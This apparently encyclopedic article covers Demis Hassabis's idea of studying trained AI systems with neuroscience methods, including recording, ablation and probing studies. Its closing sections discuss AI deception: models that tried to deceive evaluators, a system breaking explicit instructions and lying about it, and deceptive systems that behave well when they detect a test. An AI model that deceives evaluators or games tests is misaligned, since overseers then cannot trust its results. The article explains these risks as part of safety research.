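# Demis Hassabis on interpretability as a neuroscience of artificial systems

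## The 2017 proposal to study AI systems with neuroscience tools

Demis Hassabis (born 1976) is a British neuroscientist and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Since 2017 he has argued that scientists should study trained AI systems much as they study brains, by recording from single parts, looking at the activity of the whole, disabling pieces to see what fails, and running controlled experiments on behaviour. This kind of study is part of interpretability, the research that explains what a trained network computes and represents.

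Hassabis designed video games before he studied neuroscience. He received his doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from University College London in 2009 for work on episodic memory, the memory of one's own past experiences. For the thesis, *Neural processes underpinning episodic memory*, he used psychological tests, virtual reality, brain scans and a statistical method for finding information in the pattern of activity across many points of a scan. He also studied imagination in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that memory depends on. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it four years later. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis gave up the title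 of chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

### Why a trained network is a black box

A neural network consists of a large number of simple elements called units, the artificial counterparts of neurons. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. What comes out is a single number, the unit's activation. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the activation is

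a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is often very simple: it leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A representation is the pattern of activations by which the network encodes something about its input or task, such as the presence of a face in a photograph. It may involve one unit or thousands.

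Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which brings the network's outputs a little closer to the desired ones. People call the finished network a black box because nobody sets the weights by hand or writes down what they do. The term is slightly inaccurate, since an engineer can print out every weight and activation but has no explanation of what those numbers are doing.

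### Virtual brain analytics

In July 2017 Hassabis and three DeepMind colleagues, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick, published *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the journal *Neuron*. Most of the review discusses the brain as a source of ideas for new algorithms and as evidence that existing ones are on the right track. Three paragraphs near the end propose a "rather different" use of neuroscience, applying its tools to the study of AI systems. Hassabis and his colleagues wrote that these systems are so complex that researchers poorly understand what computations occur in them and what representations they form as they learn. They argued that synthetic equivalents of single-cell recording, neuroimaging and lesion techniques would help, and called this approach "virtual brain analytics".

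They do not spell out what each of those three equivalents would be, but the pairings are easy to fill in.

In single-cell recording, a researcher places a fine electrode beside one neuron in an animal and counts its spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, while the animal looks at something. According to the review, recordings of this kind from the visual cortex had already inspired several of the operations inside image-recognition networks. The equivalent method for an artificial network is to pick one unit, run many inputs through the network and record the unit's activation for each.

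Receptive field mapping goes beyond recording a cell's activity to identify which stimuli the cell responds to. With a living neuron, the experimenter presents a series of stimuli and notes which ones make it fire. A researcher can test an artificial unit the same way, or can generate stimuli that activate it. Hassabis and colleagues point to a technique they call activity maximization, in which a network learns to generate synthetic images that activate a chosen class of unit as strongly as possible. This is possible because a computer can calculate exactly how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the unit's activation, which nobody can do for a living neuron.

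Neuroimaging gives up detail to cover more of the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common form in human research, measures blood oxygen levels as a rough proxy for the combined activity of the neurons in each small volume of tissue. The equivalent for an artificial network is to record every activation in a layer, or in the whole network, for a given input. This preserves more detail than neuroimaging because it doesn't require averaging over neighbouring units.

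Neuroscientists commonly use dimensionality reduction to make this many simultaneous measurements easier to look at. If a layer has 1,000 units, its response to one input is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in 1,000-dimensional space. Dimensionality reduction maps those points into two or three dimensions in a way meant to preserve some of their structure, for example by keeping nearby points together. The researcher can then see whether, say, all the moments when a game-playing system is in danger fall into one cluster. The review cites a 2016 application of the method to neural networks.

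The last tool is the lesion. Disease, injury or surgery destroys part of a brain, and the researcher tests which abilities have been lost. Hassabis knew that this evidence can be hard to interpret. Amnesic patients who had suffered damage to both hippocampi in adulthood also had trouble imagining fictitious or future scenes, which suggested that imagination needs the hippocampus. But Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, discussed a patient known as P01 who imagined normally despite dense amnesia and the loss of half the volume of both hippocampi. The remaining tissue was still active in the scanner and may have supported P01's imagination, but no one could remove it to find out. In an artificial network, a researcher can run this kind of test through ablation, which means switching off a unit or a group of units, typically by fixing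 the activation at zero, and running the test again. The researcher can control exactly which units are switched off and can restore them afterwards.

An invented example shows recording and ablation together. Suppose a network sorts photographs into boats, cars, cats and dogs, and is tested on the same number of each. A researcher records from one unit in a late layer and finds that it responds strongly to boats and hardly at all to anything else. The researcher then switches the unit off and repeats the test.

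| Photographs (invented figures) | Unit's mean activation | Accuracy, unit on | Accuracy, unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 6.2 | 93% | 58% |
| Cars | 0.5 | 94% | 92% |
| Cats | 0.3 | 91% | 90% |
| Dogs | 0.4 | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy falls from 92% to 82.5%, and nearly all of the loss is in one class. The recording shows only that the unit's activation correlates with boats, but the ablation shows that the network relies on the unit to classify them. If other units carried the same information, switching this one off might change nothing, even if it responded strongly to boats.

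Hassabis and colleagues thought AI researchers had a large advantage over people who study brains. AI researchers have "ground truth knowledge of all components of the system" and can manipulate each one to see what it causes, which Hassabis and colleagues called "an enviable scenario" for an experimental neuroscientist. A researcher can also repeat the same experiment on the same network a thousand times with one weight changed, without drifting electrodes or tired patients. Hassabis and colleagues were still modest about results so far. They cited useful mathematical work on simplified, linear networks, which had clarified what depth contributes to learning, but said complex designs, such as networks with a separate external memory, remained difficult to characterise.

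They proposed these tools to improve engineering. They said the tools would yield "insights into the key drivers of successful learning" and expected them to become a larger part of algorithm development as designs grew more complicated. They also said the tools would make systems more interpretable, but they did not discuss dangerous behaviour or human control in the passage. Hassabis made the safety argument later. The idea was not prominent in 2017. When Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) summarised the review for a wider audience in *AI and Neuroscience*, a post on DeepMind's website, they gave inspiration and validation as the two reasons for AI researchers to look to the brain and left out virtual brain analytics.

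### The microprocessor objection

Six months before the review appeared, Jonas and Kording (2017) published a reason to doubt that neuroscience tools were worth using on AI systems. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they treated a microprocessor as though it were a brain and checked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover what engineers already knew about how it worked.

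The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari Video Game System. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's equivalent of an animal's "behaviours". In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas said the chip appealed to them because "we understand it on every level". There was also a clear standard of success, because a good method should lead towards the description that engineering students learn. In that description, a processor fetches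 an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuits that do the adding consist of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Jonas and Kording began the lesion study by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, 186 for exactly one, and 1,565 for none (the published counts add up to one more than the chip has). The transistors carry out elementary operations, such as part of an addition, and one game may need a given operation while booting when another does not. None of the 186 is therefore specific to a game, though a neuroscientist who found them might well claim to have discovered a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such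 a finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games.

Single-unit recording gave similarly misleading results. The researchers counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with curves like those in papers on the visual system, but none of the five illustrated was directly related to pixel brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

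Next, they did the equivalent of imaging by averaging the switching within regions of the chip. The resulting signals resembled recordings from a real brain, including rhythms specific to each region. Neuroscientists have read rhythms of this kind as clues to how brain areas communicate, but on the chip they are by-products. A statistical test of which regions influence which got some connections right and others wrong. In the game Pitfall, it detected no influence of the accumulator, where the chip holds the results of arithmetic, on the registers, although that influence certainly exists.

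Dimensionality reduction worked best. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. These are real features of the chip, but they explain very little about how it processes information, and Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already had the list of known signals.

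It is debatable how much of this applies to neural networks. Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising freely from processors to brains, and a trained network differs from both. But their result bears directly on the advantage that Hassabis and colleagues claimed, because the chip's investigators had complete data and could alter any component at will, yet this was not enough to understand how it worked. In the review, "ground truth" means knowledge of the parts, while in the microprocessor study it also includes knowledge of what the parts are for, which a trained network does not come with.

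Hassabis and colleagues respond to the microprocessor study only with a reminder of "the need for carefully designed hypothesis-driven experiments", citing the study as one of two references. The reminder appears in the sentence where they urge AI researchers to analyse, visualise and manipulate their networks.

The answer is short but good, because it matches part of the diagnosis. Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have meant far more if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running and so isolated one computation. They had only three games and simulated nothing beyond the start-up. A researcher can give a neural network any input. Labelling the invented boat unit a "boat detector" on the basis of the table may be no sounder than calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor", since most photographs of boats also contain water. The researcher can test whether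 the unit is responding to water by showing the network pictures of empty sea and of boats on trailers. If the unit responds to the sea but not to the boats on trailers, the label was wrong despite being based on accurate numbers.

The rest of Jonas and Kording's diagnosis is harder to address. They say that better theories would have helped them most obviously. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for adders. They also wanted methods of analysis that search explicitly for hierarchical structure. The review's call for hypotheses leaves open where the hypotheses should come from, and for a large network trained on a complicated task there is no textbook diagram to suggest them. The review is also vague about when an explanation would be good enough. Hassabis and his co-authors say elsewhere in the review that they are more interested in the brain's goals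 and algorithms than in the physical details of how it carries them out. But recording and ablation produce facts about individual parts, and in the microprocessor study thousands of such facts, all of them accurate, did not reveal the algorithm.

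## Experiments that tested the approach on trained networks

Within a year of the 2017 review, DeepMind researchers published two studies that applied its tools to trained networks, the first using behavioural tests and the second using lesions. Matthew Botvinick, one of the review's four authors, worked on both, while Hassabis co-wrote only the behavioural study.

### A psychology laboratory for game-playing agents

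For *Psychlab* (2018), Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues built a virtual testing room inside DeepMind Lab, the three-dimensional game world where the company trained many of its agents (programs that learn to choose actions by trial and reward). It is hard to tell which abilities produced a high score in an ordinary game, because most games draw on several at once and allow more than one strategy. Psychologists had spent 150 years designing tasks that isolate one ability at a time, and Leibo and colleagues borrowed them. In the virtual room, the agent stands in front of a large simulated monitor. It starts each trial by looking at a red cross and answers by turning its gaze to something on the screen. A person can take the same test using a computer mouse.

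One of these tasks is visual search, in which the subject looks for a target among distractors and the experimenter varies the number of items. People find a target that differs only in colour, or only in orientation, equally quickly however many items there are. But when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, as with a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, each extra item adds to the search time, as if people were checking the items one by one.

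The agent tested was UNREAL, one of the best of its day. After training, it found the target almost every time, as did the human observer, so accuracy scores alone would not have shown how the two differed. The human's reaction times followed the classic pattern, but in all three kinds of search, including the combined one, UNREAL's stayed flat however many items there were. Its visual system is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image at once, so extra items don't slow it down.

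The human evidence is thin, since it comes from a single expert observer who was also an author of the paper. Reaction times were in game steps, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The researchers also expected UNREAL's flat curve from its architecture. UNREAL's failures were more informative. It did no better than chance at judging which way a cloud of dots was drifting, noticing a change between two displays, or tracking several moving objects. It had a memory component, but Leibo and colleagues concluded that it had great difficulty learning to combine information over time.

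Psychlab also led to an improvement in the agent, which was the use intended in the 2017 review. Without recording from any of UNREAL's units, the researchers found that its eyesight was worse than the human's even when both saw the same 84-by-84-pixel image, and that it learned about large targets faster than small ones. They therefore gave it a crude fovea, named after the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, which kept more pixels from the centre of the view than from the edges. UNREAL's performance improved on all eight of the "laser tag" games they tried.

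### Switching off selective units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether the units with the clearest preferences matter most, a question neuroscientists can rarely settle in a brain. They studied three image classifiers. The smallest classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the next sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and the largest was a 50-layer network trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection. In the two photograph networks, they treated each feature map, meaning all the units that apply one filter across the image, as a single unit.

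They measured each unit's preference with an index adapted from neuroscience,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean activation across all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to one class only. The invented boat unit in the previous section, with a mean of 6.2 for boats and 0.4 for the rest, would score 0.88. Morcos and colleagues then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed on test images.

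A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units made very little difference when switched off. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

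Morcos and colleagues warned that methods built on highly selective units may mislead. Such units stand out in recordings, so researchers may be tempted to conclude that the network depends on them. The warning covered the search for the input that activates a unit most, which the 2017 review had recommended under the name activity maximization.

The study does not show that selective units are useless. It measured preferences for whole classes, such as "dog", and Morcos and colleagues say their result may not hold for units that prefer a feature, such as fur. They also scored each ablation by its effect on performance across all classes. Removing a unit that matters for only one of ImageNet's thousand classes would barely change that score, even if performance on that class fell sharply. Redundancy between units could also hide a unit's role.

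Ablation was much more useful for comparing whole networks. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. As they switched off more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. They also trained 200 networks of identical design on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

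### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The lesion study dealt with units one at a time. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including Hassabis and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for information spread across whole layers. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. It had no human games to learn from, so any human ideas found in it could not have been copied from people. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. The researchers studied only the network.

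McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and "mobility" gives a score for how freely a side's pieces can move. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written human chess knowledge into its code. The team wrote another 116.

They then randomly selected 100,000 games from a large archive, removed duplicate positions and calculated the value of each concept in each position. They also ran each position through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations after each of its 20 blocks of layers, which gave 16,384 numbers per block.

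A probe is a simple model that tries to predict the concept from those numbers. For a concept with a range of values, the probe was a weighted sum,

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b,

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations. Training adjusts the probe's weights to bring g(z) as close as possible to the concept's true value c, while AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to manage with a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues kept the probe simple on purpose, because a powerful one could work out the concept for itself and its success would say nothing about AlphaZero.

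They scored each probe on positions it had not seen, using

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board position, to find out what the network's processing had added, and probes that had to predict random numbers. Finally, they repeated the procedure for every block and for copies of the network saved during training. The result was a grid for each concept, showing where in the network and when in training a probe could read it.

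Training lasted a million steps, and many concepts began to emerge at around step 32,000. Early on, a probe could predict almost nothing about Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, but by step 64,000 it could predict the evaluation from the tenth block with an r² above 0.75. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, never became readable. Before seeing these measurements, Kramnik compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero, and his judgement of the play fitted the timing. He thought that the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of what pieces are worth, that the version from step 32,000 had a solid one, and that the next big improvement, by step 64,000, was in king safety. When the researchers used concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning, piece values began to contribute to the prediction at about step 16,000 and king safety at step 32,000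 or later.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept. Every concept in the study is a function of the board, so the input already contains the information. A high score means that a layer holds this information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also have detected something else that accompanies the concept in ordinary games. McGrath and colleagues call a high score "only a proxy" for the encoding of a concept and say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

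An experimenter could test whether a network uses a concept by changing the concept and watching what the network does, but this is hard in chess. Suppose a queen is shielding its own king from attack and the opponent can capture the queen. To make a matching position in which the queen is safe, the experimenter would have to move it, which would put the king in check and so change a second concept. Changing the network's activations directly would be a better test, but it could put the network in a state that no real position produces, and the output might then be incoherent.

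A drop in probe scores is also ambiguous. Scores for threats and some other concepts peaked in an early layer and fell sharply in later ones. The network may have used the information and discarded it, or kept it in a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy for human concepts reached 85% in its early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper ones, which they describe as a drift towards "alien representations". They may be right, but the drop could also occur if the deeper layers encoded the same human concepts in a more complicated way.

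### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that someone has already written down. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not have. The study, which Hassabis again co-authored, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025 as *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

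Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighting of the units in a layer. They found each direction by comparing the line of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines its search had rejected, then solving for a weighting that scored the preferred line higher. This ties the concept to AlphaZero's choices more closely than a Stockfish rule does, although they acknowledge that a network can encode a concept without using it. They discarded concepts that did not help a weaker network improve and those already well represented in human games.

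Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved positions that illustrated them, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then solved new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, though some improved much more than others.

The grandmaster study was an unusually demanding test of an interpretability result, because the explanation had to be good enough for a person to act on. It was also very small and had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from learning to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. A second group of grandmasters studying equally strong moves chosen without regard to any concept would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts.

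### The dispute over single units

Both chess studies read information from many units together. In the following years, many researchers came to believe this was necessary because single units seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores each concept as a combination of units and lets the combinations overlap. For example, a layer might have four units, A, B, C and D, and six concepts, each of which activates a different pair. Unit A is in three of the pairs, so a researcher who recorded from it alone would find it responding to three unrelated concepts. Recording from all four units would still identify the concept if only one were present. But if AB and CD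 were present together, all four units would be active, just as they would be for AC and BD. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network, which takes in the activations x of one layer, converts them into a longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|),

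where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term punishes errors in the rebuilding. The second punishes having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the four-unit example, a successful autoencoder would have six features, one for each concept. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate each feature and gives it a name, as one might with a unit.

By 2025 this was a standard first step in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described their team's method at Anthropic as finding features first and then the circuits through which the features interact. But according to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a typical feature combines a very large number of units, which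 makes it difficult to trace how the network computes it. The autoencoder also only approximates the network, so researchers can mistake its errors for facts about the original.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions based on a language model's own units could be as sparse as those from autoencoders. In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped to pioneer the study of individual units at OpenAI, argued that the field had misread its main evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he attributes the hard-to-interpret units in InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture and weak tools for studying it. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the units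 in the last layer are easy to interpret. On his account, the cat-and-car unit was responding to a V shape shared by cats and cars.

Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. He estimates that about 90% of units have one main role for each sign of activation, so a unit can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Anthropic separately found in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026) that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

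A companion paper from Goodfire tested how few units a language model needs at any moment. The model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks. inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the Goodfire team kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 units in the chosen sub-networks, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many units 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of units rose about twentyfold, so an explanation of a single prediction had far more parts in the larger model. Sparsity also doesn't establish what the units mean, since a model could need few units per token even if each unit had several jobs.

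Other researchers doubted that Cammarata had shown very much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two of the objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because someone could know what most units do without knowing how the billions of connections between them produce an answer.

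If Cammarata and Anthropic are right, the comparison with single-cell recording is stronger than it was a few years ago, and recording from one unit is again a sensible way to begin. Superposition had not made networks less like brains, however, since Morcos and colleagues cite animal studies in which individual neurons carried mixed information about many stimuli and researchers could read the task accurately only from a whole population. The 2018 warning also still applies after the newer findings, because a unit can have one clear meaning and still make no difference when switched off. And the meaning researchers assign to a unit depends on what they thought to show it. On Cammarata's reading, the cat-and-car unit looked for years like proof that networks mix up their concepts because nobody had tried the right shape.

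## Why he wants systems understood before AGI, and how far proof is possible

In 2017 Hassabis and his co-authors offered the tools of neuroscience to engineers who wanted better algorithms. By 2023 he was calling on researchers to use the same tools for urgent safety work before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

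### The panel at MIT

He made the case in October 2023, at the tenth-anniversary meeting of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. He credited neuroscience with a huge contribution to AI but thought that "perhaps the peak of that has passed now" (CBMM, 2023). The best systems had become feats of engineering and looked less and less like brains. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just told the meeting that after 50 years he no longer believed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better.

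Hassabis said AI should now take "analysis techniques" from neuroscience. He called the work of Chris Olah, who studies the insides of language models at the AI company Anthropic, some of the best of its kind, and said the field needed "like 100x more research on that".

He also said that understanding lags behind because AI is an engineering science, in which "you have to build the artifact first" and only then can you take it apart. Building it is already very hard, and by then the engineers have moved on to the next one. Tomaso Poggio, who chaired the panel, cited electricity as a precedent. Electric motors and telegraph lines appeared within about 20 years of Volta's battery, but Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism came much later.

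This explanation conflicts with his demand that systems be understood before AGI, because if researchers can study a system only once it exists, they can't understand AGI before someone builds it. Hassabis has argued both for developing methods on today's models, in the hope that they carry over, and for building a more capable system in isolation and studying it before release.

He wanted universities to do much of the work. They could stay out of the race to build the largest models, he said, because the leading laboratories would probably give them early access for analysis and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Google DeepMind had some neuroscientists, but laboratories like it didn't attract enough of them. An audience member said academics also needed the means to train many small models under controlled conditions, to test many hypotheses. Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever,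 then chief scientist of OpenAI, both answered by talking about access to existing models.

Another questioner asked about psychophysics, the controlled measurement of how behaviour changes with a stimulus. Hassabis called it "exactly what we need", mentioned Psychlab as a perhaps premature attempt, and said the field should push much harder on behavioural tests "as opposed to just the neural recording equivalent". One reason for such tests is that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could beat the world champion and still do strange things in unfamiliar positions. He expected other systems to have similar gaps in their knowledge. Hinton's practical concern was that a chatbot with web access could read about the experiments people were running on it.

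### The argument in four steps

Hassabis gave a fuller account of his reasons in early 2024, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Demis Hassabis*. (He refers to the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023 as "a few months ago".) His answers are scattered over an hour of conversation, but they fit together as an argument:

1. Present methods of analysis are too weak. Patel asked whether anyone could find the place in a network that improves at both language and code. Hassabis doubted that the techniques were good enough, and brought up virtual brain analytics as the kind of research that was missing.
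2. Better methods could make an advanced system less foreign. Patel worried that a system smarter than people might think in alien concepts. If researchers could analyse its concepts and representations, Hassabis replied, "maybe then they're not so alien to us", and people could keep track of what it was learning.
3. Without more understanding, nobody can say what a safe system would have to satisfy. Patel asked what would need to be true of a model that might speed up its own improvement before Hassabis would carry on developing it. Hassabis said he would need "a lot more understanding of the systems than we do today" before he could confidently answer.
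4. Researchers should have the right tests ready before such systems arrive. He wanted "ideally formal proofs", expected these to be hard to get, and would otherwise want "at least empirical bounds around what these systems can do".

Hassabis mentioned interpretability to Patel as one idea among several, along with tougher evaluations, narrow AI tools that help people analyse a more general system, and sealed-off simulations for risky experiments. He did not tell Patel that interpretability would produce the proofs. Other researchers made the link between understanding a network and proving something about it.

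His wording elsewhere is sometimes stronger. In *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, he told Hannah Fry that he hoped for provably safe architectures on which different countries and people could run their own systems, but he did not describe a method. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he asked for guardrails "not movable by very highly capable systems", a form of control that could be achieved without proof.

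### Deception and systems that explain themselves

Hassabis told Patel that he regards deception as one of the "root node traits that you don't want", using the term for the point from which every branch of a tree diagram grows. If a system can deceive the people testing it, its good results on every other safety test may be worthless. He gave Fry this as his reason for making deception the first dangerous capability to test for. At MIT he had asked how researchers could define deception precisely enough to test for it. The problem has since become less hypothetical. In an interview with Big Technology after his Nobel Prize, he discussed recent models that had tried to deceive their evaluators.

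Patel also asked what might make him halt a model's training. Hassabis imagined a system that did something its developers had explicitly told it not to do and then lied about it. He said that ideally the developers would pause and find out why before continuing.

An honest system could also help people understand it. Hassabis compared this to playing chess against Garry Kasparov or Magnus Carlsen. He couldn't come up with their moves, but he could follow their explanation of a move afterwards. An AI system might likewise explain reasoning that no person could have produced.

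A system's explanation of itself is useful only if the system is honest, and the explanation can't establish that. Hassabis seems aware of this, since he makes self-explanation conditional on being "confident that your system is exposing what it actually thinks". That confidence has to come from behavioural tests, which a deceptive system might recognise and pass, or from inspecting the network, for which he says present methods are too weak. Self-explanation might therefore extend what interpretability can do, but it can't replace it.

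Chess makes the problem look easier than it is, because a listener can check a chess explanation. If Carlsen says that a sacrifice wins the queen in four moves, Hassabis can play the moves through without relying on Carlsen's honesty. A listener can also check a mathematical proof, which Hassabis suggests a system might supply for some of its conclusions. But a listener can't check a system's statement about why it recommended one plan over another in this way. Even an honest statement might be wrong, since people are often sincere and wrong about their own reasons.

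### What a proof needs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three things a safety guarantee would require. The first is a specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The second is a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The third is a verifier, which produces a checkable argument that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. One of the paper's more modest examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

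They argue that testing alone is not enough for systems as consequential as aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. They cite bridges as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the modern failure rate is below 0.4% per decade.

Testing can still put a meaningful upper limit on a system's failure rate. If a self-driving car's true failure rate is r per mile, the chance that it covers N miles without a failure is about e^(−rN). At a rate of three failures per million miles, it would complete a million miles without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees such a record can reject any higher rate with at least 95% confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues say this record shows that the rate is "probably" below one in a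 million, but the same calculation supports that claim with only about 63% confidence.

Both figures hold only if the test miles resemble future miles. They might not, for example if other drivers grow more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. A deceptive system is a worse problem, because it may behave well specifically when it detects signs of a test. The fallback Hassabis would accept is therefore weakest against deception, the trait he most wants to exclude.

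Proofs also depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system proven safe over n steps, relative to a world model that has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. The proof then supports only a (1 − ε)ⁿ probability that the system is safe in reality. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that probability is about 37%.

They also distinguish proof from understanding, which Hassabis does not do in his argument. A verifier could in principle establish that a system's outputs are safe even if the system remains a black box. Interpretability becomes important when checking every case would take too long.

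### Proving that a small network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network makes a proof about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers (the design behind most language models), each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer and a single attention head, the component that sets how much the network draws on each item in the input. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

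There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove the accuracy of one of these networks by running it on every input. This quickly becomes impossible for longer sequences, so Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is smaller by one, wherever the two appear, and then copies what it attends to. Inputs are hard when other numbers are close to the largest. If the input is one 50 and three 49s, the 50 still gets about 53% of the attention.

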